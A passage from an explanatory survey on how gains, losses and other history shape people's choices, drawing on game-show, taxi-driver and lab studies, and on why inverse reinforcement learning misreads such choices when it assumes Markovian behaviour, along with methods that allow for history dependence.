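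*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) examined the decisions of 151 game-show contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. It classified contestants as losers if their average remaining prize would be in the lowest third for that round even if they eliminated the smallest prize next, and as winners if it would be in the highest third even if they eliminated the largest. In the Dutch games, where the average starting prize was about 400,000 euros, contestants accepted 31 per cent of offers when they were neither winners nor losers, 25 per cent when they were winners and 14 per cent when they were losers. Losers accepted the least often even though the banker offered them a larger share of their average remaining prize. Winners and losers also accepted relatively few offers in the other two countries.

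Frank, a Dutch contestant, opened a briefcase that cut his average remaining prize from 102,006 to 2,508 euros. He turned down 2,400 euros, then an offer worth 105 per cent of his average remaining prize. Finally, he rejected 6,000 euros for an even chance of 10 or 10,000, and won 10. Susanne, a very lucky German contestant, refused 125,000 euros when her briefcase was equally likely to hold 100,000 or 150,000, and won 150,000.

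Frank's choices could still be Markovian. Everyone in an edition starts with much the same list of prizes, so we can infer from the remaining prizes which ones have gone. Frank might always gamble between 10 and 10,000 euros, however he came to face that choice. To test whether the past matters, we can compare people who face similar sums after starting with different expectations. Post and colleagues did this by comparing the three countries, whose average starting prizes ranged from about 25,000 to 400,000 euros, and by running classroom games in which one set of prizes was ten times as large as the other. Changes in the stakes through good or bad luck during the game affected choices much more than differences in the stakes at the start.

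The classroom games are useful here because television producers chose contestants differently in each country. Together, the comparisons are good evidence that people respond to what they had expected to win as well as to what they can still win. A state for these players would need to include a *reference point*, the amount against which they judge gains and losses. Post and colleagues propose one that adjusts only partly to events, so Frank might still judge outcomes as if 100,000 euros were at stake.

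A moving reference point can also make people abandon their plans. "Stop if I lose 50 euros, otherwise keep playing" is a history-dependent plan, but someone who maximises the expected utility of the total has no reason to break it halfway through. In *More skill, less bias?*, a study of online poker, Lambrecht (2023) notes that recent work attributes loss-chasing and the house-money effect to *dynamic inconsistency*, a conflict between what people planned and what they later want. If that is right, the survey by Lazzati and Metelli may have measured plans, since someone who imagines having lost money may answer differently from someone who has just lost it.

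### Paper losses and realised losses

Studies disagree about whether people take more or less risk after losing. Imas (2016) suggests in *The Realization Effect* that the answer depends on whether the loss is *realised*, as when an investor sells shares that have fallen in price, or exists only on paper. Using new and existing data, he shows that people avoid risk after a realised loss but take more risk after a comparable paper loss.

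A realised loss and a paper loss can leave a person with the same total. If people respond to the two differently, the total alone is not a sufficient state. The state could need only a little more information, such as how much the person has gained or lost since they last realised a gain or loss.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber replicated the realisation effect and extended the test to gains. According to *Wealth effects and exchange media*, they also found that people do not chase paper losses when the gambles lack *positive skew*, meaning a small chance of a large win. This makes sense if people chase losses because one lucky result could recover everything they have lost. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, studied gambles with negative skew, meaning a small chance of a large loss. People took more risk after gains and less after losses,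 and it made little difference whether the gains and losses were realised. The realisation effect therefore seems real but limited to certain kinds of gamble, so an analyst can't assume that every risky choice depends on when the person last realised a gain or loss.

### Taxi drivers who earned the same amount at different times

Researchers can use taxi records to compare drivers who reached the same running total of earnings in different ways. Hourly earnings vary, and many drivers can choose when to stop working.

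In 1997, Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler found that New York taxi drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers aim for a daily income and go home once they reach it. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), Farber used records of every New York taxi trip over five years and found that drivers generally work more when they can earn more. Even if a driver did have a fixed daily target, he would need to remember only how much he had earned that day, not when he had earned it.

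Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used the trips of more than 37,000 New York drivers in 2013 to estimate how an extra 10 per cent of the day's earnings, or about 26 dollars, changed the chance that a driver who finished a trip after 8.5 hours would stop for the day. They controlled for the driver, hours worked, time, weather and the neighbourhood where the trip ended.

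| Hour in which the driver earned the extra 26 dollars | Change in the chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% |
| 2 | +0.4% |
| 3 | −0.4% |
| 4 | +1.0% |
| 5 | +3.6% |
| 6 | +4.9% |
| 7 | +7.9% |
| 8 | +10.2% |

These are relative changes. The chance of stopping is normally 13.2 per cent, and extra money earned in the eighth hour raises it to about 14.5 per cent. The effects for the first four hours are too small to distinguish from zero, but those for the last four are clearly positive. Two drivers with the same total earnings therefore have different chances of stopping, depending on when they earned the money.

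Thakral and Tô explain this with a reference point that follows the driver's expectations after a delay:

new reference point = θ × old reference point + (1 − θ) × income the driver now expects for the day

If θ is 1, the reference point stays fixed all day, and if θ is 0, it adjusts at once. In either case, the timing of earnings would not matter. The estimates imply that the reference point absorbs about 40 per cent of a surprise within an hour and 90 per cent within four hours. A driver who unexpectedly earns 26 dollars still feels about 16 dollars ahead an hour later, but less than 3 dollars ahead after four hours. In the model, each dollar matters less to drivers who are ahead of their reference point, so those with a recent windfall have less reason to keep working.

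Under this explanation, the running total alone is not enough to define the state, but adding the reference point and the income the driver expects for the day would be.

Thakral and Tô also checked several other explanations. One is that drivers who earned more had worked harder and so were more tired. To test this, the researchers isolated the part of each driver's earnings that could be predicted from the speed of nearby taxis. The estimates became less precise, but the most recent earnings still had a strong effect. A need for cash is also an unlikely explanation, since drivers who owned their taxis, and so had wealth or could borrow, responded more strongly than other drivers.

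### Distant drop-offs and tired workers

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, argue that drivers stop after a good hour because the next one is likely to be bad. A long trip out of Manhattan pays well but often leaves the driver somewhere with few passengers. In their 2012 data, drivers earned about 39 dollars an hour on trips within Manhattan. Trips to the Bronx paid 14 to 17 dollars an hour more, but drivers who then looked for passengers there earned 16 to 19 dollars an hour less than in Manhattan until the end of their next trip. Their model, in which drivers weigh future earnings against the cost of working longer, reproduces the stronger effect of recent earnings without a reference point.

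If Buchholz and colleagues are right, the missing part of the state is the taxi's location, not anything the driver remembers. Location does matter. When Thakral and Tô added the drop-off neighbourhood to their analysis, the effect of money from the eighth hour fell from 16.5 to 10.2 per cent. An effect remained even though these controls should remove much of the location problem. They may not remove all of it, since they do not allow a neighbourhood to be better for finding passengers at some times of day than at others.

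The two teams also disagree about whether high earnings predict high or low earnings later. Thakral and Tô find that a high-earning hour tends to be followed by another, after controlling for time and weather, while Buchholz and colleagues find that earnings fall after unusually profitable trips. Both could be true if busy periods last for hours but long trips end where passengers are hard to find.

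The other objection would apply even if drivers' pay varied at random. Suppose a worker is rested on half of all days and tired on the other half. She always stays for another hour when rested, but when tired she stays only if the pay is high. Suppose also that she is still at work and the pay is now low. If the pay was also low in the previous hour, she must be rested, because otherwise she would have left already, so she stays. If it was high, there is an even chance that she is tired and will leave. High earlier pay therefore predicts quitting, although her decision depends only on her current pay and energy.

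Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, prove that this happens under general conditions, and that it can make recent earnings seem to matter more than earlier ones. This is the pooling problem again, but the differences are between one person's days rather than between people, so allowing for each driver's usual habits, as Thakral and Tô do, cannot remove it.

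To see how much it matters, Bessone and Pugliese used data on 452 people in Chennai, India, who typed data for up to 28 days and could largely choose their own hours. Pay per unit of work switched at random between a low and a high rate during the day. A standard analysis gave the same pattern as for the taxi drivers, with workers more likely to stop if they had earned more and recent earnings mattering most. Bessone and Pugliese then looked only at workers whose latest rate had been low. Anyone who stays for low pay late in the day would also have stayed for high pay earlier, so in this group the earlier rates are no longer a sign of who is tired. Among these workers, earlier rates had no such effect on stopping, effort or breaks.

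This correction cannot estimate the effect of the most recent pay, where Thakral and Tô found the largest response, and it assumes that tiredness lasts through the day. But on some days the workers received a large bonus for staying until exactly five o'clock, so few of them could have left selectively. On those days, workers who had earned more still showed no sign of making less effort or taking longer breaks. A separate payment for a compulsory task, which workers learned about only moments before they began it, also did not affect how much they worked afterwards. These workers seem to have ignored money they had already earned.

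Typists in Chennai may differ from taxi drivers. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* finds support for income targets in Singapore, using the money that drivers lose when passengers cancel or fail to appear. An absent passenger doesn't take the taxi to a distant suburb, and drivers can't decide to stay at work because they foresee the loss, so neither objection applies as easily. However, drivers who cared only about their running total would also respond to lost income. The evidence that timing matters as well comes mainly from New York, where recent earnings clearly help to predict when drivers stop. It is still uncertain whether this is because drivers remember those earnings.

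### Balloons and past bursts

In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) instead included people's past results in the reward they inferred. Twenty-three students in Beijing each inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Every pump added 10 points, but if the balloon burst, the student lost all the points from it. The balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so the best policy was to stop after 64. The students averaged 29 pumps per balloon, though about a quarter of the balloons burst before the students chose to stop.

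Within one balloon, the number of pumps already determines the points at stake, so adding those points to the state would change nothing. Any dependence on history has to come from earlier balloons. Liu and colleagues therefore let the reward for each pump number depend on 11 features, such as whether the previous balloon had burst at that number and whether the student had stopped there. They then split the students into a bolder and a more cautious half. The number of pumps so far had more weight for the bolder students, while a burst on the previous balloon and the average point at which their balloons had ended mattered more for the cautious ones.

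These weights are weak evidence of history dependence, because Liu and colleagues did not compare their model with one that left out the earlier balloons. They report only that their model predicted the bolder students better than the cautious ones. With 30 balloons per student, they also had too little data to fit the model to each student separately, so differences between students could explain some of the apparent effect of earlier balloons.

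Even if past bursts do affect these choices, they may not belong in the reward. The students did not know how likely the balloons were to burst, so each burst gave them information. Suppose a student stops at 30 pumps because the last balloon burst at 31. She may believe that 31 is dangerous, but the model represents this as a change in how much she likes being at 31. Telling her the true odds would distinguish these explanations. She would then ignore the last burst if she had been learning from it, but would still avoid 31 if she had the inferred reward.

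## What goes wrong when inverse reinforcement learning assumes Markovian choices?

In the balloon study, an apparent preference could have been a belief. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can make this kind of mistake whenever choices depend on something its model of choice leaves out.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two reasons for inferring rewards from choices to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell: to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that lets it behave well. A reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does, and it may still apply when the policy does not. If Ines's fridge breaks, her rule for evenings when it is stocked or bare no longer applies, but knowing how much she enjoys cooking still helps to predict what she will do.

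### Three models of choice

To infer rewards from choices, an analyst has to assume how rewards lead to choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the three most common assumptions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the person takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

| Choice model | Probability of action a in state s |
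|---|---|
| Optimal | Equal for all actions with the highest Q(s, a), zero for the rest |
| Boltzmann-rational | Proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)) |
| Maximum causal entropy | Proportional to exp(Q′(s, a)/α) |

In the second model, people choose better actions more often, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the third, they maximise the expected return plus α times the randomness of their choices, and Q′ includes this bonus for later steps. Such a person avoids plans that work only if every step goes right, such as a train journey with several tight connections.

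In all three models, the probabilities depend on the state and nothing else. They even leave out the time step, so Ines's takeaway on the Sunday before a long trip would already violate them. The Markovian assumption comes in again when the analyst works out the probability of a whole record. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, state it openly: if the policy is stationary and Markovian, then

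P(record | reward) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × π(a₃ | s₃) × …

where π is the policy that the reward function implies. The analyst then picks the reward function that makes the record most probable, or uses Bayes' rule to give each candidate a probability.

### A consistent person who looks indifferent

Suppose Ines plays the earlier money game many times, and a coin toss decides whether she has nothing or 1,000 euros before her last choice. With her square-root utility function, she always takes the sure 50 euros when she has nothing and the 50% chance of 150 euros when she has 1,000.

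An analyst whose state is only "last choice of the game" sees her gamble half the time. Let w be what 150 euros are worth to her, on a scale where 50 euros are worth 50 and nothing is worth 0. The Boltzmann model implies

log odds of gambling = β(w/2 − 50)

An even split means log odds of zero, so w must be 100 whatever β is. The other two models also give w = 100. Under the optimal model, Ines would choose both actions only if they were exactly tied, and the third model is the same as the Boltzmann model when no later choices remain. On this scale, 150 euros are worth 87 to her when she has nothing and 147 when she has 1,000, so the estimate is wrong in both cases.

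The analyst could instead estimate β by assuming that Ines values money at its face value. The gamble is then worth 75, and she would choose it half the time only if β were zero, so the analyst would conclude that she chooses at random.

In fact, nothing about her choices is random. Someone who knows only the state has one bit of uncertainty about each choice, and someone who also knows the running total has none. More data would not help the analyst, because the average surprise of any Markovian model, in bits per choice, is the sum of three parts:

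surprise = uncertainty that remains when the history is known + conditional mutual information + mismatch with the average policy

For Ines, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. Changing the reward function or β affects only the third part, which is already 0 because the fitted model predicts an even split. If the analyst checks the model by comparing predicted and observed frequencies, they will match exactly.

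The model's predictions go wrong when Ines has 1,000 euros more or less often than before. If she has 1,000 euros nine times out of ten, she gambles 90 per cent of the time, but the model still predicts 50 per cent. Refitting the model with β fixed at 0.1 per euro raises w to 144. If she has 1,000 euros only one time in ten, refitting lowers w to 56, even though her preferences haven't changed in either case.

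The model also fails if the mix stays the same but the sure amount changes. The table assumes that w is 100, β is 0.1 and the analyst values sure amounts at face value.

| Sure amount (euros) | Ines gambles | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 88% |
| 40 | 50% | 73% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 27% |
| 80 | 0% | 5% |

When the sure amount is between 40 and 60 euros, it doesn't affect Ines's choice, which depends only on her total. But because she gambles half the time at 50 euros, the model assigns the two options nearly equal value there and predicts that she will gamble steadily less as the sure amount rises.

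### The same errors in other settings

The example contains three separate errors. The inferred reward is wrong, consistent behaviour looks random, and predictions fail in new conditions. Mistaking collusion for weak competition in the laboratory market was a case of inferring the wrong reward.

A medical record may lack observations that the decision-maker had. This can make nearly optimal decisions look poor and the inferred rewards misleading, as Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a doctor who lowers a dose because the patient reacted badly last month will seem erratic if the record contains only today's readings. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal.

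Learning has a similar effect. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on reward inference from imperfect people assumes that their policies stay fixed. Suppose someone tries two restaurants equally often during the first 50 dinners, then goes to the better one 95 per cent of the time during the next 50. Over all 100 dinners, they choose the better one 72.5 per cent of the time. The log odds of that choice are 0.97 overall, compared with 2.94 for the later dinners, so a Boltzmann model fitted to all 100 would estimate the person's preference at about a third of its actual strength.

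In Ines's game, a wrong reward function at least reproduced her average behaviour, but that is not always possible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention and looked for the rewards, noise levels and discount rate that best explained them. Even the best combination did not reproduce the driver's behaviour. Limited attention need not involve memory, but the result shows that a flexible reward function cannot compensate for every mistake in the choice model.

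### How sensitive are inferred rewards?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a small mistake in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, so analysts cannot assume that weak history dependence is safe to ignore. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The table gives their results for the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models.

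| Mistake in the choice model | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount of noise (β or α) | The ranking of policies is still correct |
| Slightly wrong discount rate | No limit on the error below 0.5 |
| Slightly wrong transition probabilities | No limit on the error below 0.5 |
| Slightly different action probabilities | No limit on the error below 1 |

The optimal model does not tolerate mistakes of any kind.

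If a person's noise level is the same in every state, assuming the wrong level is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the person's β is twice what the analyst assumes, the inferred rewards are twice as large. This result usually doesn't apply when the analyst mistakes history dependence for noise, because history dependence tends to make a person look more random in some states than in others.

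A small error in the assumed discount rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose someone can pay 950 euros now to receive 1,001 euros in the next period. If they value next period's money at 95 per cent of today's, the deal is worth 0.95 × 1,001 − 950, a gain of about 1 euro. At 94 per cent, it is a loss of about 9 euros. The discounted payment and the price nearly cancel out, so a small error in the discount rate can exceed the difference between them. An analyst who sees the person accept and assumes 94 per cent has to conclude that the person especially likes the later payment or doesn't much mind the earlier one.

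Errors in the transition probabilities can do the same. They are unavoidable if the environment's next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. If Ines's food keeps for only two evenings after a shopping trip, for example, no table of probabilities based on tonight's fridge alone is correct.

The result about action probabilities depends on people being nearly indifferent between their options. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. The two policies are almost identical, but the reward functions are as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem may be confined to reward functions close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. But requiring larger rewards doesn't solve it by itself, because large rewards can cancel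 out, as in the 950-euro example.

These worst-case results prove that no general guarantee exists, but they do not show that errors are usually large. Skalse and Abate also leave risk aversion to future work. Their distance compares the inferred reward with a true reward on the same states. Ines has no such true reward, because no reward that ignores her total can express her preferences.

### The case for optimism

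Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny change in the assumed behaviour can, in the worst case, produce a very large error in the inferred reward. However, their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

They also prove a positive result. Let θ be the numbers that define the reward function. Then

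average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to θ. The main condition, *log-concavity*, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but find that many natural biases satisfy it.

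Researchers tested the idea in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft. The simulated players misjudged the controls, cared too much about the near future or had not finished learning. Errors in the inferred reward grew smoothly with errors in the model of the player. The researchers then collected games from ten people. As they made the assumed policy more like these people's play, their estimate of the landing pad's position, the only unknown in the reward function, steadily improved.

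This is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about history dependence. Hong and colleagues compared the model with a policy trained on all ten people's games together, not with the people themselves. In their framework a policy uses only the current state, so the training averaged out memory and differences between players. The simulated learners had also stopped learning before the games began, so their policies did not change.

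Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure error by the numerical difference between reward functions. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

Where the bound holds, the error can still be large even if the model fits well. The divergence in the formula compares the two policies at the person's *true* reward, which the analyst doesn't know. If Ines's true reward is the euro amounts and β is 0.1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she will gamble 92 per cent of the time. She gambles 50 per cent of the time, so the divergence is large (0.64 nats), but the model fits her average behaviour perfectly under the wrong reward the analyst has chosen.

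In simulations from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), assuming Boltzmann choices when people had a different bias made the inferred rewards much worse. But in many cases, identifying the right type of bias was enough, even with the wrong value for its strength. By analogy, a model that includes the running total might be useful even if its utility function is only roughly right, though the simulations did not test this.

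### Demonstrations meant to teach

People may also choose differently because they know someone is learning from them. A cook who wants to teach food safety might wash their hands slowly and in full view after touching raw chicken. Ho and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 60 participants each, and analysed data from 59 participants in the first and 58 in the second.

In the first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The teaching group earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know the goal performed after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route made it clearer where the person was heading. The teaching group took that route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

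In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a points penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching visited a greater variety of safe colours and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. In a grid without chance events, a person who always took the same action in the same state could not revisit a tile and still reach the goal, because they would repeat the same loop forever. The people who revisited tiles and reached the goal must therefore have varied their choices at random, or responded to the time step or to what they had already shown.

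There is a good reason to respond to what one has already shown. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, model a teacher who gains from every increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function:

teacher's reward = ordinary reward + κ × (observer's new belief − old belief)

Suppose the observer thinks an orange tile is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and expects people to step on it with probability 0.5 if it is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous. One step raises the observer's belief that the tile is safe from 50 to 83 per cent, a second raises it to 96 and a third to 99. If a step is worthwhile only when it adds at least 10 percentage points, the teacher steps on orange twice and then stops. The teacher's choice changes at the same grid position because the observer's belief has changed. Adding that belief to the state would make the teacher Markovian.

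The experiments do not establish that people keep track of the observer's belief in this way. The teaching model assigns probabilities to whole routes, but Ho and colleagues averaged these into one set of action probabilities per state when they fitted the model to the second experiment. They did not test whether the same person acted differently on the same tile depending on what the observer had already seen. A later paper, *Communication in Action* by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, gives a fuller account of how people plan such demonstrations and how observers interpret them.

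A standard IRL algorithm learned the true rewards more accurately from people who were teaching than from people who were just doing the task, even though teaching violates the usual assumptions of IRL. The orange tile helps explain why. When the teacher stops stepping on it, an observer who assumes Markovian choices becomes only slightly less confident that it is safe, dropping from 96 to 93 per cent, because the useful evidence from the first two steps far outweighs the misleading evidence from the third.

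Milli and Dragan used the data from the second experiment to ask which mistake is worse: treating a teacher as someone just doing the task, or treating someone just doing the task as a teacher. They prove that the second is always at least as bad, provided that an observer who takes actions at face value learns at least as much from teachers as from non-teachers. In the data, taking actions at face value worked at least as well as assuming that people were teaching, even for those asked to teach, though the difference for that group was not significant. One reason may be that only 70 per cent of that group fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one.

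Their paper also shows that choosing the choice model that better predicts actions can make inferences about rewards worse. In a small constructed example, one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does, but gives a lower probability to the rewards that produced them (0.125 compared with 0.148). (The paper prints a smaller number than 0.148 because of a wrong exponent, but its conclusion is correct.) Including history may therefore improve predictions of what people do next without improving the estimate of what they want.

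### When a Markovian model is good enough

Some analysts only want to predict or copy behaviour in the conditions where they observed it. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward function does not matter for this purpose as long as it helps with imitation. A Markovian model can in principle match how often a person takes each action in each state, even if the person's policy depends on history.

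Even so, the copy may lose something the person cares about. A machine that copies Ines's average policy gambles half the time, whatever the total. It earns the same average as she does, 562.50 euros per game including the coin toss, but it finishes with nothing in one game out of eight, which never happens to Ines.

Even with a correct choice model, using the inferred reward in a new environment is riskier than using it in the original one. Skalse and Abate show that under the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, all the reward functions that fit a policy rank the alternatives the same way in the original environment. If the transition probabilities or the discount rate change, those reward functions may rank the alternatives differently.

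Weak history dependence does little harm to the inferred reward if it hardly changes the odds. For the person who cooks 51 per cent of the time after cooking and 49 per cent after a takeaway, the log odds stay within 0.04 of zero. But history can shift the odds substantially even when it provides little information about each choice. In Ines's diary, last night's dinner provides only 0.067 bits about her choice, yet her log odds of cooking are 0.85 after cooking and −0.41 after a takeaway. Pooling her choices gives log odds of 0.20, which would be read as a mild preference for cooking, even though she usually orders a takeaway the night after having one.

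Leaving out the running total is also harmless if the total has no effect on the choice, as with linear or exponential utility, or if it varies too little to matter. If Ines always had between 900 and 1,100 euros before her last choice, the gamble would be worth between 73.56 and 73.80 euros to her. She would always prefer it to a sure 50 euros, and an analyst could predict that choice just as well without knowing her total.

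## How can preferences be inferred from history-dependent choices?

Lazzati and Metelli point out that if the running total of rewards affects a person's choices, the state used in inverse reinforcement learning would have to contain the entire sequence of past states and actions. The analyst can't add just the running total to the state, because the rewards needed to calculate it aren't known yet.

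By Ines's fourteenth evening, the fridge example allows 514,229 different sequences of fridges and dinners, counting that night's fridge, but at most 40 running totals. Few of the sequences would appear twice in years of diaries.

A reward function defined on whole histories can also fit any choices. Whatever Ines did, her choice is the best one under a function that assigns 1 to that action after that history and 0 to every other action. Such a function doesn't predict what she will do after histories she hasn't had yet. A useful method therefore has to limit how the past can matter.

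### Utility learning

Lazzati and Metelli let the past affect choices only through the running total of rewards, and they assume that the analyst already knows the rewards. In a game played for money, for example, the analyst knows how many euros the player wins and only has to infer how much the player values each total. They call this *utility learning*. Earlier methods for inferring attitudes to risk in MDPs assumed Markovian policies, whereas Lazzati and Metelli assume that the person follows the policy that maximizes E[U(return)], which may depend on the running total. They require the utility function U to increase with the total, and they fix its scale by setting the utility of the lowest and highest possible totals.

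Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests whether a proposed utility function fits the choices.

1. Estimate from the records how often the person finished with each total, and calculate the average utility of those totals.
2. Work backwards, with the running total in the state, to find the highest expected utility that anyone could have reached.
3. Subtract the first number from the second. If there are records from several environments, add up the gaps.
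4. Accept the function if the sum is within a chosen tolerance.

In the money game, Ines takes the sure 50 euros when she has nothing and gambles on 150 when she has 1,000. Under the square-root function, her gap is zero. Under a linear function, which represents risk neutrality, her gap is 12.50 euros, because she averages 562.50 and could have averaged 575 by always gambling. A tolerance of 5 euros would therefore rule out risk neutrality, but a tolerance of 15 would not.

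The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a function that fits.

1. Start with any increasing utility function and find the best policy for it.
2. Simulate that policy and count how often it reaches each total.
3. Raise the utility of totals that the person reached more often than the policy did, and lower the utility of totals that the policy reached more often.
4. Adjust the curve as little as possible so that it still increases and is not too steep, then repeat. At the end, take the average of all the curves.

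If the search for Ines's utility function starts from a straight line, the best policy is to always gamble, which leads to 0, 150, 1,000 or 1,150 euros, each a quarter of the time. Ines instead finishes with 50 euros half the time, and with 1,000 or 1,150 a quarter of the time each. The algorithm therefore raises the utility of 50 euros, lowers that of 150 and leaves those of 1,000 and 1,150 unchanged. If the utility of 50 euros rises to 80 and that of 150 falls to 135, the sure amount is better when she has nothing (80 against 67.5) and the gamble is still better when she has 1,000, so the new curve reproduces all her choices.

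Both algorithms round the rewards to limit the number of totals, and both need a way to sample each action's outcomes. Under the guarantees that Lazzati and Metelli prove, halving the error takes four times as many recorded games when testing a single function, and sixteen times as many when searching for one.

### Why many utility functions fit the same choices

In Lazzati and Metelli's two-step example, a person chooses between two actions that lead to these totals:

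| Action | Total of 1 | Total of 1.5 | Total of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The person chooses A. If U(2) = 2, this means that

0.4U(1) + 0.5U(1.5) + 0.2 ≥ 0.2U(1) + 0.8U(1.5)

or, after rearranging,

U(1.5) ≤ ⅔ × (1 + U(1))

This choice is quite informative because B has a higher average (1.4 against 1.35) and a narrower spread, so nobody who is risk-neutral or consistently risk-averse would choose A. But very different functions still satisfy the inequality, such as one with U(1) = 0.5 and U(1.5) = 0.9 and another with U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6.

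Suppose the same person must now choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The gamble has an expected utility of 1, so the first function predicts that the person will gamble and the second predicts that they will not. The original choice doesn't support either prediction.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen even if only the transition probabilities or only the rewards change. In one of their examples, a person prefers equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. Two utility functions fit this choice and differ only in the utility of 0.75, which is 0.02 in one and 0.99 in the other. The second option is then changed to a 30 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. Under the first function, the second option now ranks higher (0.597 against 0.505), while under the other, the first option still does (0.748 against 0.597).

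Observing choices in more environments rules out some of the candidate utility functions. If the person in the two-step example also prefers the gamble to the sure 1, U(1) cannot be more than 1, which eliminates the second function. The analyst can then narrow the range for U(1) by varying the chance of winning 2. Ten questions that each halve the range would locate U(1) to within 0.002, provided the person never made a mistake. Lazzati and Metelli prove that knowing the best policies in every possible environment would determine the whole utility function.

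Most records of choices cover only a few environments, which were not chosen to be informative. When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on answers from their survey, it converged fastest with very large steps, whichever utility function it started from. They attribute this to the many utility functions that fit one person's answers about a single game.

They leave learning the rewards and the utility function together to future work. The two are hard to separate. Someone who chooses a sure 50 euros over a 50% chance of 150 may dislike risk, or may enjoy a 150-euro prize less than twice as much as a 50-euro one.

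### Rewards with a memory

The past can also matter for reasons unrelated to risk. In an earlier example, a takeaway was worth 2 to Ines, but only 1 if she had also had one the night before. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) represents such preferences with a *reward machine*, which has a few internal states and rules for how each event changes the internal state and what reward the event brings. Ines's machine needs only two internal states, one for evenings after a takeaway and one for all other evenings. Her reward is Markovian in the larger state that combines the fridge and the internal state.

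The analyst has to infer the machine's rules from the person's choices, and many sets of rules are possible. Two internal states, two kinds of event and three possible rewards allow 1,296 sets. Increasing the internal states and the kinds of event to four each raises the number to more than 10¹⁷.

Topper and colleagues therefore use a random search. They run the recorded events through a candidate machine to find its internal state before each action, then use the Boltzmann model to calculate how probable the actions were. Next they change some of the machine's rules at random and keep the new machine if it scores better. At first they also keep many machines that score worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck, but they keep fewer as it continues. Simpler machines have a higher prior probability.

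The analyst must specify the number of internal states, the possible reward values and the events that might matter. Topper and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a simulated expert moved around a grid.

| Task | Internal states | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, but dry off first if wet | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
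| Bring coffee to an office | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with strong coffee worth twice as much as weak | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.00 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert made random mistakes, while the learner chose the best actions for the machine it had inferred. These results show that the inferred machines were good enough to act on in the same grid, but not that they matched the true ones or would work elsewhere. Topper and colleagues say the results compare favourably with an earlier method, but also report that the earlier method was too slow to run on these problems.

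### Goals that change along the way

A person or animal may also pursue different goals at different times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called SWIRL. It assumes a few hidden goals, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching goals depends on the current goal and location, and the reward can depend on the last few locations. The algorithm alternately estimates which goal was active at each moment and improves the reward functions and switching probabilities.

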